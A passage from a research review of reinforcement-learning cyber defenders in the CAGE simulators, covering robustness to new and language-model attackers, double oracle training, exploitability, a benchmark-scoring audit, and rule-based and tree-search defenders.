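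| Only restores hosts | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 |

Since the new attacker is weaker, the losses of the first five defenders must come from how they learned. The restore-only rule also did better against the new attacker, so retaking cleaned machines does not make the task harder for every defender that cleans them. But these five lost only 3 to 15 points and remained far ahead of the baselines. Much of what they had learned carried over to the new attacker, though some of it suited only the old one. The hierarchy improved, perhaps because it was less closely fitted to either attacker, but it was still the worst of the six.

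*Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) tested more attackers on a much smaller problem. It used an attack graph, which maps the steps open to an attacker and the further steps each one makes possible. One attacker moved through the graph at random, one completed each level before going deeper, one followed each branch to its end, and one knew the whole graph and took the shortest route to each target. Nyberg and Johnson trained a PPO defender against each attacker and another against a random mixture of all four, then tested every defender against every attacker.

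The defender trained against the level-by-level attacker scored highest against its own training opponent, but significantly worse than the others against different attackers. The defender trained against the branch-by-branch attacker scored lowest against its own opponent and much better against the rest. Choosing a defender by its training score would therefore have been a mistake. Nyberg and Johnson published these scores only as bar charts. They also note that a change of attacker does not affect a simple rule that reacts to alerts, so generalising across attackers is not in itself an advantage of learning. Their episodes averaged only nine steps, too short to test long-term planning.

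### A more destructive attacker in CAGE 4

Rice and colleagues wrote an impact-focused attacker for CAGE 4 by hand. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. It gains full control of machines faster, spends more of its time disrupting services and is more likely to return to machines it already controls. Over 100 episodes, both defenders lost about six times as many points against this attacker as against the standard one. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

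KEEP was also tested against intermediate versions of the attacker. The first uses the new probabilities for its moves but, like the standard attacker, chooses its next machine at random. The others add an increasing preference for machines the attacker already controls.

| Attacker | Weight on machines it already controls | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No preference | −187 |
| Faster and more destructive | No preference | −317 |
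| Faster and more destructive | 4% | −325 |
| Faster and more destructive | 16% | −539 |
| Faster and more destructive | 32% | −773 |
| Faster and more destructive | 48% | −928 |
| Full impact-focused attacker | 64% | −1,116 |

Only about 130 of the 928 additional points lost come from the faster and more destructive moves. The rest come from the attacker's preference for machines it holds, so every machine the defender fails to clean adds more to the losses. The losses grow steadily as this preference strengthens, and KEEP does not suddenly stop working at any level.

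A developer who tested KEEP only against the scripted attackers in the Trident framework would get the opposite impression, that it copes very well with new attackers. Masukawa and colleagues built Trident to test learned defenders, and it includes eight scripted attackers as well as a language-model attacker. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against the eight scripts, it scored better against seven of them (−98.52 to −165.87) than against the standard attacker. Against the eighth it scored −205.66, which is 18 points worse than against the standard attacker, though repeated runs of the same policy against the standard attacker differed by up to 15 points. KEEP's average over the eight scripts is about −129.

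### A harsher task or poor generalisation

A lower score against a new attacker can mean that the attacker would do more damage to any defender, or that the policy has learned the wrong habits for it. Let $J(\pi, X)$ be the average score of defender $\pi$ against attacker $X$. If $\pi_A$ trained against attacker $A$ and $\pi_B$ is a defender of the same design that trained against attacker $B$, the fall in score has two parts:

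$$J(\pi_A, A) - J(\pi_A, B) = \underbrace{J(\pi_A, A) - J(\pi_B, B)}_{\text{harsher task}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_B, B) - J(\pi_A, B)}_{\text{poor generalisation}}$$

To separate them, a study would have to train the same design from scratch against the new attacker, with the same observations and amount of training, and then score both defenders against both attackers. It would need several random seeds because KEEP's results vary considerably between training runs. Nobody has published this comparison for the impact-focused attacker.

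The closest substitute is an experiment in which Rice and colleagues continued training the public version of KEEP against the new attacker. The average gains in the three runs were 72, 109 and 26 points. If we use these agents in place of $\pi_B$, poor generalisation explains only 3 to 12 per cent of the 928-point fall. But these gains may understate the problem, because an agent that starts from a policy fitted to the old attacker may not find a very different policy. In a similar experiment with the version that puts 32 per cent of its weight on machines it holds, two of the three runs made KEEP worse.

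A defender could in principle avoid most of this loss. Rice and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that reads the simulator's true state and restores each compromised machine at most once every 30 steps. Against the impact-focused attacker, it scored −274.88, about 841 points better than KEEP. The rule uses information that no real defender has, so the gap reflects both KEEP's poor decisions and its incomplete view of the network.

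Another of their tests suggests that the defenders' incomplete view matters a great deal. They added a rule to KEEP that could order up to 77 extra Restores per episode. The rule improved the score against the impact-focused attacker by 241 points when it used the true state, but by only 35 points when it used just the alerts available to the defenders, which is within the variation between identical runs. The comparison is rough because the simulator discarded the orders that both versions sent to busy defenders. It still suggests that retraining alone would not recover all 841 points, because some depend on knowing where the attacker is.

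The fall to −1,115.65 is therefore strong evidence that KEEP performs badly against this attacker, but weak evidence about why. Similarly, good scores against Trident's eight scripts don't prove that KEEP generalises, because those attackers may be less harmful and a defender trained on them might score better still. Running a few untrained baselines against every new attacker, as Wolk and colleagues did, is an easy first check on how harmful that attacker is.

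### Attackers that adapt to the defender

Tests with scripted attackers show how a defender copes with particular changes in the attacker. A stronger test is to train an attacker against the defender after the defender's own training has ended. Wolk and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which learned defenders did well against fixed attackers but worse against attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

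Masukawa and colleagues used a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan attacks in two simulators, CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel. They trained a separate planner against each defender, using feedback from the planner's earlier attempts, and kept the defender fixed. They also trained an ordinary DRL attacker against each defender and tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without training it for the task. Lower scores are worse for the defender.

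| Defender | Standard attacker | GPT-4o | DRL attacker | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −351 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −192 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −845 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Five independent PPO agents | −171 | −324 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO agent in Cyberwheel | 4,575 | 1,919 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average performance loss of 628 per cent. That figure depends heavily on how well each defender did against the benchmark's standard attacker. The second version of H-MARL has the lowest score in the last column, yet its loss is only 138 per cent because it was already losing 941 points to the standard attacker. The scores are more informative than the percentages. All four CAGE 4 defenders did much worse against an attacker trained to beat them than against the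 standard one.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the language model. Against H-MARL Expert, Rice and colleagues' handwritten attacker did almost as much damage as the trained language model (a score of −843 compared with −850). Against the Cyberwheel defender, the ordinary DRL attacker did slightly more damage than the language model. The study also has no defender trained against the new attackers and no baseline that does nothing, so these scores, too, don't separate the harshness of the attackers from poor generalisation by the defenders.

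*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared DRL attackers with language-model attackers in three settings. H-MARL Expert defended in CAGE 4, and hierarchical DRL agents defended Cyberwheel networks of 100 and 1,010 hosts. Three versions of the DRL attacker and three language-model attackers each ran for 200 episodes. An attack counted as successful if it disrupted at least one host during the episode.

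| Successful attacks (%) | CAGE 4 | Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best DRL attacker | 78.5 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Best language-model attacker | 18.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |

On the largest network, the DRL attackers never succeeded, but the language-model attacker succeeded in more than half of its episodes. Testing with only DRL attackers would therefore have given the defender a perfect record because those attackers had failed to learn the task, not because the defence was strong. The language-model attacker's results also depended on which model it used. Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in security, was the best in all three settings, while DeepHat, another security model, never succeeded.

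The 78.5 per cent result against H-MARL Expert shows that the defender can't reliably prevent all damage by a trained attacker. Whether the defender does worse against this attacker than against the standard one is unclear, because Shaikh and colleagues do not report how often the standard attacker disrupts at least one host. A single disruption in up to 500 steps may also do the team little harm.

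The language models in both studies are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Most were small, and those in Shaikh and colleagues' tests had no training for the task. Their low success rates in CAGE 4 are therefore a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Mixing attackers and choosing specialists

The simplest remedy is to vary the attacker during training. At the start of each episode, the program picks attacker $\mu_i$ with probability $w_i$, and the defender learns to maximise

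$$\sum_i w_i\, J(\pi, \mu_i)$$

The probability of each attacker matters because the defender will trade worse performance against a rare attacker for better performance against a common one. Wolk and colleagues trained one of their agents mainly against Meander. Over 100 steps, it scored −18.24 against Meander, the best of their agents, but −19.82 against B-line, the worst.

A mixture also prepares the defender only for attackers that resemble those in it. The agent that trained equally on B-line and Meander lost the most when it met the modified Meander. In Nyberg and Johnson's attack graphs, defenders trained on all four attackers did not do significantly better, on average across the tests, than defenders trained on only one, for three of the four attackers. Ramamurthy and Dhir's general defender, which learned to face both CAGE 2 attackers on many networks, did worse against each attacker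 than a specialist did on the standard network. None of these mixtures contained more than four attackers, so they are weak evidence of what a large and varied set could achieve.

Specialist policies avoid the compromise because each is trained against one type of attacker. The controllers in the first CAGE winner and its successor identify the attacker and select the matching policy. This works well when the attacker is one of the known types. But a controller that has only a B-line specialist and a Meander specialist must assign every new attacker to one of them, and if it chooses only once per episode, it can't correct a mistake. A safer controller would also detect unfamiliar behaviour and switch to a cautious general policy, which would itself need testing against new attackers.

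### Self-play and double oracle training

In self-play, the attacker and defender each train against the other's latest policy. This produces new attackers without anyone writing them, but the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. For example, the defender learns to guard server 1, the attacker switches to server 2, the defender follows, and the attacker returns to server 1. Wolk and colleagues describe earlier work on network defence that used self-play with a pool of past opponents and still struggled to settle on a good policy against a changing attacker. Later work by the same team produced a more robust defence by simplifying the problem to one of optimal stopping, in which the main question is when to act.

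The double oracle algorithm keeps every earlier policy so that neither side can forget how to handle an old strategy. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a version for network defence:

1. Start with a small set of attackers and a small set of defenders.
2. Find the best mixture for each side, as a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies.
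3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
4. Add each new policy that improves on its side's mixture, then repeat from step 2 until neither side can improve.

Suppose two defenders lose the following numbers of points to two attackers:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Defender 2 | 40 | 20 |

A team that always uses defender 1 can lose 50 points, and one that always uses defender 2 can lose 40. If it uses defender 1 a third of the time and defender 2 otherwise, it loses 30 points on average to either attacker. The attacking side's best mixture uses each attacker half the time. In step 3, the algorithm looks for a new attacker that makes the defenders' mixture lose more than 30 points on average. Unlike ordinary mixed training, the algorithm calculates the attackers' probabilities from the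 results, so weak attackers drop out and dangerous ones are used more often.

When the new policies are exact best responses, the algorithm reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Finding an exact best response is intractable in a simulator of realistic size, so DRL is used to find approximate ones, which takes two new training runs each round. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* uses a learned controller to narrow the defender's choice of actions, which speeds up the defender's training.

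### What exploitability guarantees

Exploitability measures how much the attacker gains by switching to its best response to a fixed defender. If $L(\pi_A, \sigma_D)$ is the average loss that attacker $\pi_A$ inflicts on defender mixture $\sigma_D$, and $\sigma_A$ is the attacker's current mixture, then

$$E(\sigma_D) = \max_{\pi_A} L(\pi_A, \sigma_D) - L(\sigma_A, \sigma_D)$$

In the example, if a new attacker made the mixture lose 45 points, the mixture's exploitability would be at least 15. An exploitability of zero would guarantee that no attacker following the simulator's rules could raise the defender's average loss, whether or not it was in training and whatever its goals were.

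Measured exploitability can be negative because DRL finds only approximate best responses. True exploitability can't be negative, since the attacker could always keep its current mixture and gain zero. A negative measurement therefore indicates that the new attacker did worse than the existing mixture and was not a best response. The defence may have become very strong, or the attacker's training may have failed, and it is impossible to tell which from the measurement alone.

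Such failures can be large. In Masukawa and colleagues' results, the second version of H-MARL scored −315 against a DRL attacker trained against it and −941 against the standard script. Its exploitability relative to the script would be about −626 if measured with that DRL attacker, but at least 1,301 if measured with the trained language model. A measured value is only a lower limit on the true exploitability, so developers should try several kinds of attacker and report the result for the strongest.

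Even an exact value of zero would apply only to the simulated problem, not to a different network, an attack technique missing from the simulator or users who behave differently. The value limits only the average loss, so individual episodes can be much worse. If the defence is a mixture of policies, that limit also depends on the attacker not knowing which policy is in use. The evidence on new attackers comes from simulators, except for a Swedish cyber-range study that also varied its attackers.

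### Misleading the defender

An attacker can also target the defender's own decisions. Wolk and colleagues point out that a learned defender is part of the system under attack and may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In network defence, the inputs are mostly alerts and records of activity, some of which an intruder can influence. The intruder could use this influence to stay hidden, or to create misleading alerts that prompt the defender to use Restore, which interrupts users' work and could cause the outage the attacker wanted.

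Wolk and colleagues did not test this risk. The attackers in the experiments above were all trained or scripted to take over and disrupt machines and had no separate ability to falsify what the defender sees, so the results don't measure resistance to deliberate deception. Masukawa and colleagues' planners could also practise repeatedly against a running copy of the defender, another advantage that a real intruder might lack. But anyone can make such a copy of KEEP or H-MARL Expert, because their code and weights are public.

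## What a benchmark score measures

Most of the CAGE 4 scores quoted so far are averages over 100 episodes, and researchers often treat a difference between two scores as evidence that one method is better. Hicks and colleagues call robust evaluation, including statistical significance, one of the three core challenges for reinforcement learning in this field. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of the CAGE 4 scores. They read the simulator's code, reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, retrained KEEP and checked what information five published results tables include.

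### What goes into a CAGE 4 score

An episode's score is the sum of its penalties, which TTCP set by zone and mission phase. For example, a failed service request in the restricted zone next to Operational Zone A loses three points in the first phase but one during Zone A's mission. These weights reflect the designers' priorities, which another organisation may not share. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that rewards built from many such penalties and incentives can bias agents towards suboptimal and riskier solutions.

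In the audit, a defender that did nothing scored −6,592.68. KEEP avoids about 97 per cent of that loss and H-MARL Expert about 98 per cent. H-MARL Expert's remaining loss is nearly a third smaller than KEEP's.

The score also depends on the wrapper, the program that turns the simulator's data into an agent's observations. TTCP's submission guide (2024) lets each team supply its own. The American company PUNCH Cyber found that the standard wrapper omits the results of the Analyse action, so it wrote wrappers that add them (*PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions*). Agents from different teams can therefore receive different observations as well as choose actions differently. The official script also takes the reward from the wrapper, so a team could in principle alter its own score. Rice and colleagues report no case of this, and TTCP reserves the right to remove entries that exploit such a loophole.

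### Reproducing the two reference defenders

Rice and colleagues ran the public weights of both defenders with fixed software versions. Their own program logged the reward and the action the simulator executed at each step. In many of the KEEP runs, it also logged which hosts the attacker held. The official script saves neither the reward for each step nor the hosts the attacker held, so its output is not enough to check individual decisions.

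| Defender | Published score | Average of four new runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores are therefore reproducible. The audit's criticisms concern what people conclude from them.

### Orders to a busy defender

The simulator accepts an order for every defender at every step, even though a Restore takes five steps. It handles each order as follows:

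1. It checks whether the defender already has an action in progress.
2. If the defender is free, the simulator starts the new action. If not, it ignores the order without an error message and records a Sleep.
3. After working out the other penalties, it deducts one point for every Restore it received, including those it ignored.

If a defender orders a Restore at step 10 and repeats the order at each of the next four steps, the simulator reinstalls one machine and deducts five points.

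According to the documentation, agents should wait for an action to finish, but the standard observations do not show whether a defender is busy. An agent that relies on them has to track its own action times. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their wrappers read the busy signal from elsewhere in the simulator. Even with the signal, an agent may not wait. The language-model defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) had it, but its prompt did not offer Sleep as an action. Rice and colleagues point to 101 of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode, in which it typically noted that a decoy was still in progress and ordered an Analyse anyway.

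To measure the cost of such orders, the researchers switched off each defender's busy check without retraining it.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Additional Restore charges | 103.45 | 145.98 |

Removing the check more than doubled H-MARL Expert's reported loss, even though the agent executed exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes. For KEEP, the small difference between the points lost and the additional charges is within the noise. Without the checks, the gap between the two defenders shrinks from 50.89 points to 4.49. Both defenders used the checks in their published results, so this problem does not affect those scores, but it could badly distort the score of an agent without such a check.

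Ignored orders can also distort experiments in which a person or a rule overrides a defender. This happened to Rice and colleagues when they tested their supervisory rule, which orders Restores on compromised machines, against their impact-focused attacker. The rule seemed to recover 48.7 per cent of the extra losses for KEEP but only 14.0 per cent for H-MARL Expert, so they first concluded that the hierarchical defender was harder to direct. But H-MARL Expert's agents had been busy more of the time and had missed more of the orders. When the rule waited for each agent to be free, the figures rose to 67.3 and 58.7 per cent.

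In another of their tests, decoys seemed to lower a hand-written defender's score by 244 points. The difference fell to 41 points once both the supervisor and the defender waited for agents to be free.

### The charge for each Restore

A defender that never repeats an order still loses one point for each Restore. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which account for 27.3 per cent of its loss. The difference in Restores accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders.

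The Restore penalty may not be a mistake. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime, and a benchmark should discourage needless reinstallation. But the team also loses points separately when users fail at their work because their machine is being restored. A competitor who relied on the published penalty tables, which omit the flat penalty, would have underestimated how many points a Restore loses.

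Without the penalty, the two defenders' scores would be only about 11 points apart. This doesn't show which defender would score higher if both were trained without the penalty, because either might then learn to restore more often.

### Why one average is one draw

The official script fixes the random numbers that determine the network and the behaviour of attackers and users, but not those KEEP uses to choose its actions. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios and got scores of −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51.

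They split the variation between episodes into two parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the score in scenario $i$ on run $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ reflects how hard the scenario is, and $e_{ij}$ is the part that changes when the policy draws different random numbers. The standard deviation of $a_i$ was 21.03 points and that of $e_{ij}$ was 59.39, so the policy's draw accounts for

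$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} = 88.9\%$$

of the variance. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 71.6 to 99.8 per cent, because a few episodes vary enormously between runs. One different action can change what the attacker and the users do for the rest of the episode, and $e_{ij}$ includes those effects.

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the whole test. For 100 episodes it is

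$$\frac{\sqrt{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

Against the impact-focused attacker, the standard error rises to 32.4 points.

Always taking KEEP's most probable action would remove this source of randomness, but it also makes KEEP a much worse defender, with the same weights scoring −552.22. Papers therefore need to report how the agent chose its actions alongside its score.

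KEEP's version of the evaluation script has another fault, which affects only parallel runs. With 12 parallel workers, it tests at most 12 different scenarios, however many episodes it reports. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that was produced this way.

### Telling a gap from noise

If two defenders have standard errors $SE_1$ and $SE_2$ in separate tests, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

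$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

Two equally good defenders will differ by more than about twice this amount only one time in twenty. For this test, the table uses 6.3 points for KEEP and about 5 for H-MARL Expert. It assumes that the leaderboard entries vary as much as KEEP does, because the leaderboard doesn't report their spread.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
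|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP and H-MARL Expert | 50.9 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| The same two without the Restore charge | 10.6 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| First and second on the leaderboard | 4.7 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Third and fourth on the leaderboard | 24.5 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

H-MARL Expert clearly scores better than KEEP under the benchmark's rules. The top two entries on the leaderboard, at −113.81 and −118.46, are too close to rank. Two equally good defenders would differ by at least that much about 60 per cent of the time, and a gap of this size would need about 1,400 episodes for each defender to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

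The third and fourth entries probably do differ in performance. Both came from PUNCH Cyber and follow the same hand-written routine of analysing machines and restoring the infected ones, but they receive the Analyse results differently. If their scores are no noisier than KEEP's, implementation details may change a score by about 25 points.

Testing two defenders on the same scenarios removes only the variation due to the scenarios, which is about 11 per cent of the total for KEEP. In one comparison of KEEP with itself, one run beat the other in 66 of the 100 episodes. That difference would be significant in a simple test that counts wins, even though both runs used the same policy.

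### Retraining the same recipe

Repeated evaluation measures the noise around one set of weights. A claim that a method is better also has to allow for differences between training runs. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with its busy check in place, three random seeds gave the following results after 2,000 updates, each averaged over four evaluations:

| Training run | Average score | 95% interval |
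|---|---|---|
| First seed | −316.72 | −339 to −294 |
| Second seed | −218.71 | −234 to −203 |
| Third seed | −189.97 | −192 to −188 |
| Public weights | −191.34 | −203 to −180 |

The same training recipe can therefore produce an agent that matches the public weights or one that loses 125 more points. The standard deviation of the three results is about 66 points. If two methods both varied this much and each were trained three times, their averages would have to differ by about 150 points to pass the usual significance test. That estimate is rough because it rests on only three runs, two of which were still improving when training stopped. Still, the 127-point difference between the best and worst runs is larger than the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. One trained copy of each defender is enough to compare two finished programs, but it is weak evidence that graph networks or hierarchies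 are better in general.

The public weights can't settle this, because KEEP's repository doesn't record how long they were trained or how its developers chose them. The public training program also differs from whatever produced them, since by default it builds a slightly smaller network. It generates 25 episodes per update but trains on only five. Training on all 25 raised the first seed's score from about −317 to −254 for the same number of episodes used, but made no clear difference for the second. Masukawa and colleagues' retrained KEEP scored −202.34, which is within the range of scores from repeated evaluations of the public weights, so that score alone doesn't show whether retraining changed anything.

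### Two measures of recovery precision

Some studies also report recovery precision, the percentage of a defender's recovery actions that were correct. There are at least two ways to define "correct". One requires that the attacker held the machine just before the action finished. By this standard, 45.6 per cent of KEEP's Restores were correct. On average over time, the attacker held 18.9 per cent of the defended machines, so KEEP chose much better than chance.

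The other standard counts a Restore as correct if an alert had named the machine since its last Restore or Remove, and 71.6 per cent of the same Restores met it. An old alert still counts until the defender takes one of these actions on the machine, and ordinary users also set off false alerts. Rice and colleagues kept a list of machines named in such alerts during supervised runs against the standard attacker. The list covered 38 per cent of the defended machines at a time, and the attacker held only 28.5 per cent of those listed.

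ACDZero reports a precision of 71 per cent for its agent and 61 per cent for KEEP, but it does not define a correct recovery. KEEP's precision ranges from 46 to 72 per cent depending on the definition, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

High precision doesn't guarantee a good score either. Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that ordered a Restore whenever a machine was known to be compromised. Precision rose to 65.2 per cent, but the score fell to −520.29 because the rule sent about 400 orders per episode and only about 74 took effect. When the rule waited for agents to be free, the simulator executed exactly the same actions, but the score was −192.84, indistinguishable from KEEP's. Precision should therefore be reported with the number of Restores ordered and the number carried out.

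### What a score must state to be comparable

Rice and colleagues argue that two scores are comparable only if their publishers state four things about each:

- which code and trained weights produced it
- the random seeds, the number of episodes and the spread of results
- the scenario and the exact scoring rule
- the attacker

They checked the final leaderboard and four papers from 2026 that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or H-MARL. None of these sources stated all four items. The table lists the main omissions and discrepancies.

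| Source of the scores | Main problems |
|---|---|
| CAGE 4 leaderboard | Gives one average per entry, with no weights, seeds, spread or attacker |
| Masukawa and colleagues | The settings stored with their retrained KEEP differ from those in the paper |
| ACDZero | Takes KEEP's average from the leaderboard but gives a spread only a third as large as the audit's, and leaves precision undefined |
| Qu and colleagues | Use seven defenders instead of five, compare with the weaker H-MARL Meta and share code only on request |
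| Shaikh and colleagues | Do not identify the H-MARL weights or give seeds or a measure of spread |

CAGE 2's leaderboard was more informative, stating the seed and giving a 95 per cent confidence interval for each entry. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the organisers, provides some of the missing information for CAGE 4. According to Rice and colleagues, it gives a spread of scores for the best agent from each of the top four teams and tests those agents against stealthier and more aggressive attackers.

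The choice of baselines also affects how impressive a new result looks. KEEP, which came fifth of 14 on the leaderboard, became a standard baseline because other researchers could run it. H-MARL Expert, published after the competition, would have come third. An agent that beats KEEP may therefore still be well behind the best competition entry.

PUNCH Cyber says its repository includes the agents it submitted, among them those that came third and fourth with scores of −142.72 and −167.25. This conflicts with Rice and colleagues' statement that none of the four entries above KEEP released code or trained weights. The third- and fourth-placed agents follow hand-written rules, so they have no trained weights to release. Researchers who want a stronger baseline than KEEP could run these two agents.

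### Limits of the audit and the organisers' responses

The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders, and the researchers retrained only KEEP. They did not run an agent that relies on the standard observations, so the effect of ignored orders on such an agent is unknown. CAGE 2 cannot have the same problem because its actions each take one step. Nobody has checked Cyberwheel, another open simulator, for this problem.

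The organisers commented on some of these issues before the audit. In April 2024, they confirmed that the simulator ignores further orders while a defender is busy and said this was intended. In a separate discussion about Restore costs that spring, they wrote that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code unchanged, because changing it would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. The October 2025 version that Rice and colleagues audited still omits the Restore charge from its penalty tables.

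The other defenders' developers may have simple explanations for some of the discrepancies, but when Rice and colleagues published the audit, they had not yet asked Masukawa's team, ACDZero's developers or Qu's team.

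## Rules, planning and tree search

Any defender has to allow for the later consequences of its actions, but approaches differ in when those consequences are predicted. People who write rules predict them once, in advance. A DRL agent learns to predict them during training, and a planner predicts them again before each decision.

| | Hand-written rules | Tree search | DRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
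| Needed in advance | Someone who knows which response suits which warning sign | A simulator of the network and its attackers | A simulator and time to train |
| Needed for each decision | Alerts | The simulator, kept up to date, and an estimate of where the attacker is | Alerts |
| After a change to the network | Works if the rule doesn't name particular machines | Works once someone updates the simulator | Works if the policy's design allows for the change, otherwise needs retraining |
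| Time per decision in CAGE 2 | Negligible | 5 to 15 seconds for good results | About 0.0001 seconds |

### Playbooks and hand-written defenders

A playbook needs no simulator and almost no computing time. A rule that isolates any office computer with a known ransomware signature also covers a new office computer from the day it arrives. But rules allow only for consequences their author thought of. In CAGE 2, a rule that restores whatever raised an alert did far worse than the learned defenders, though this one-line rule doesn't represent the best that people can write.

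More carefully designed rules did well in CAGE 4, where PUNCH Cyber's two hand-written agents finished ahead of KEEP without access to the attacker's true position.

Rice and colleagues wrote several rule-based defenders as controls for their audit. Besides the one that reads the simulator's true state, they tested three that see only alerts. The simplest one analyses a machine after one alert and restores it after a second, or as soon as it finds confirmed malware. Another also puts a decoy on each server when no other action is needed, and the third places up to three decoys on every machine.

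The published scores for the alert-only rules come from tests where a supervisor that knew the true state could also order Restores. The table compares these scores with those of the learned defenders that had the same supervisor. We assume that the rules faced the impact-focused attacker, as the defenders in the neighbouring tests did.

| Defender | Supervisor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads the true state | No | −275 |
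| Alert-only rule | Yes | −373 |
| Alert-only rule, one decoy per server | Yes | −381 |
| Alert-only rule, up to three decoys per machine | Yes | −413 |
| H-MARL Expert | Yes | −428 |
| KEEP | Yes | −491 |

With the same help from the supervisor, all three alert-only rules scored better than both learned defenders. This is weak evidence about how rules would perform alone, because that help roughly halved the losses of both learned defenders. An unsupervised rule would also miss many intrusions, since in supervised runs of KEEP against this attacker, only 48 per cent of the machines the attacker held had unhandled alerts.

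### Drones that report a silent neighbour

The clearest win for hand-written rules over DRL came in the third CAGE challenge, where 18 drones relay messages for people on the ground. Every drone has dormant malware installed at the factory. At each step, the malware has a 5 per cent chance of activating on a random drone, where it takes control and starts to spread or disrupt traffic. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and the defence loses a point for each message that fails.

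In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) compared PPO with a protocol they designed for this challenge. Each healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at every step (the canary). When malware takes over a drone, the broadcasts stop. Neighbours that notice this spread a warning that names the drone (the whistle), and try to block its traffic and retake control. A drone with no infected neighbours removes any intruder on itself that has not yet gained full control. The drones move constantly, so each one keeps rebuilding its list of neighbours.

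| Defence | Average score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| None | −8,292 |
| PPO | −7,618 |
| Simple rule that only removes intruders from the drone itself | −7,397 |
| PPO with messages between drones | −6,745 |
| Canaries and whistles | −1,578 |
| Seven hand-written agents and eleven PPO agents | −1,488 |
| No malware at all | −355 |

Some messages fail even without malware because no route exists. The hand-written protocol prevented about 85 per cent of the loss that malware causes, and the better of the two PPO teams prevented about 19 per cent.

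One reason was that PPO's standard observation covers only the current step, so the agent can't tell that a neighbour has just gone silent. The researchers therefore gave PPO a new observation that used the canary messages to mark which neighbours probably needed fixing. This supplied the diagnosis that the hand-written protocol relies on, but PPO's score rose only from −7,618 to −6,884. Removing the penalty for unroutable messages during training did not clearly help either.

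Changing how the agents trained helped much more. Hicks and colleagues started with one PPO agent in a team with 17 hand-written agents and gradually increased the number of learners to 14, beyond which performance declined. This supports their view that having 18 agents learn at once was a large part of the problem, although they did not try methods that share information between agents during training.

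The best mixed team beat the purely hand-written one by 90 points, about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. That probably overstates the benefit, since the researchers chose the best of several mixtures. The protocol is also obviously vulnerable to false canaries and whistles. The challenge did not test this because its simulated malware never sends them, but a real attacker who knew the protocol probably would.

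A single agent can also use both rules and learning. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in branches ordered by priority.

### How tree search chooses an action

A planner uses a model of the network to compare possible futures before it acts. Monte Carlo tree search does this by sampling, because there are far too many futures to check them all. The version that Hammar and colleagues used for CAGE 2 works as follows:

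1. Draw one possible current state of the network from the defender's belief.
2. Starting from the present, follow the tree of actions and observations, taking the action with the highest selection score at each point, until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
3. Add the actions available there as new branches.
4. Simulate some further steps with a simple default policy, then estimate the rewards after that.
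5. Add the total to the average of every action along the path, and start again.

When the time runs out, the defender takes the first action with the best average. The selection score in the second step is

$$\hat{J}(h_k) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h_{k-1})}{N(h_k)}}$$

Here $h_k$ is the sequence of events ending with the action being considered, $\hat{J}(h_k)$ is the average return after that action, and $N(h_k)$ is the number of simulations that included it. $N(h_{k-1})$ is the number that reached the point just before the action, and $c$ controls how much the search explores.

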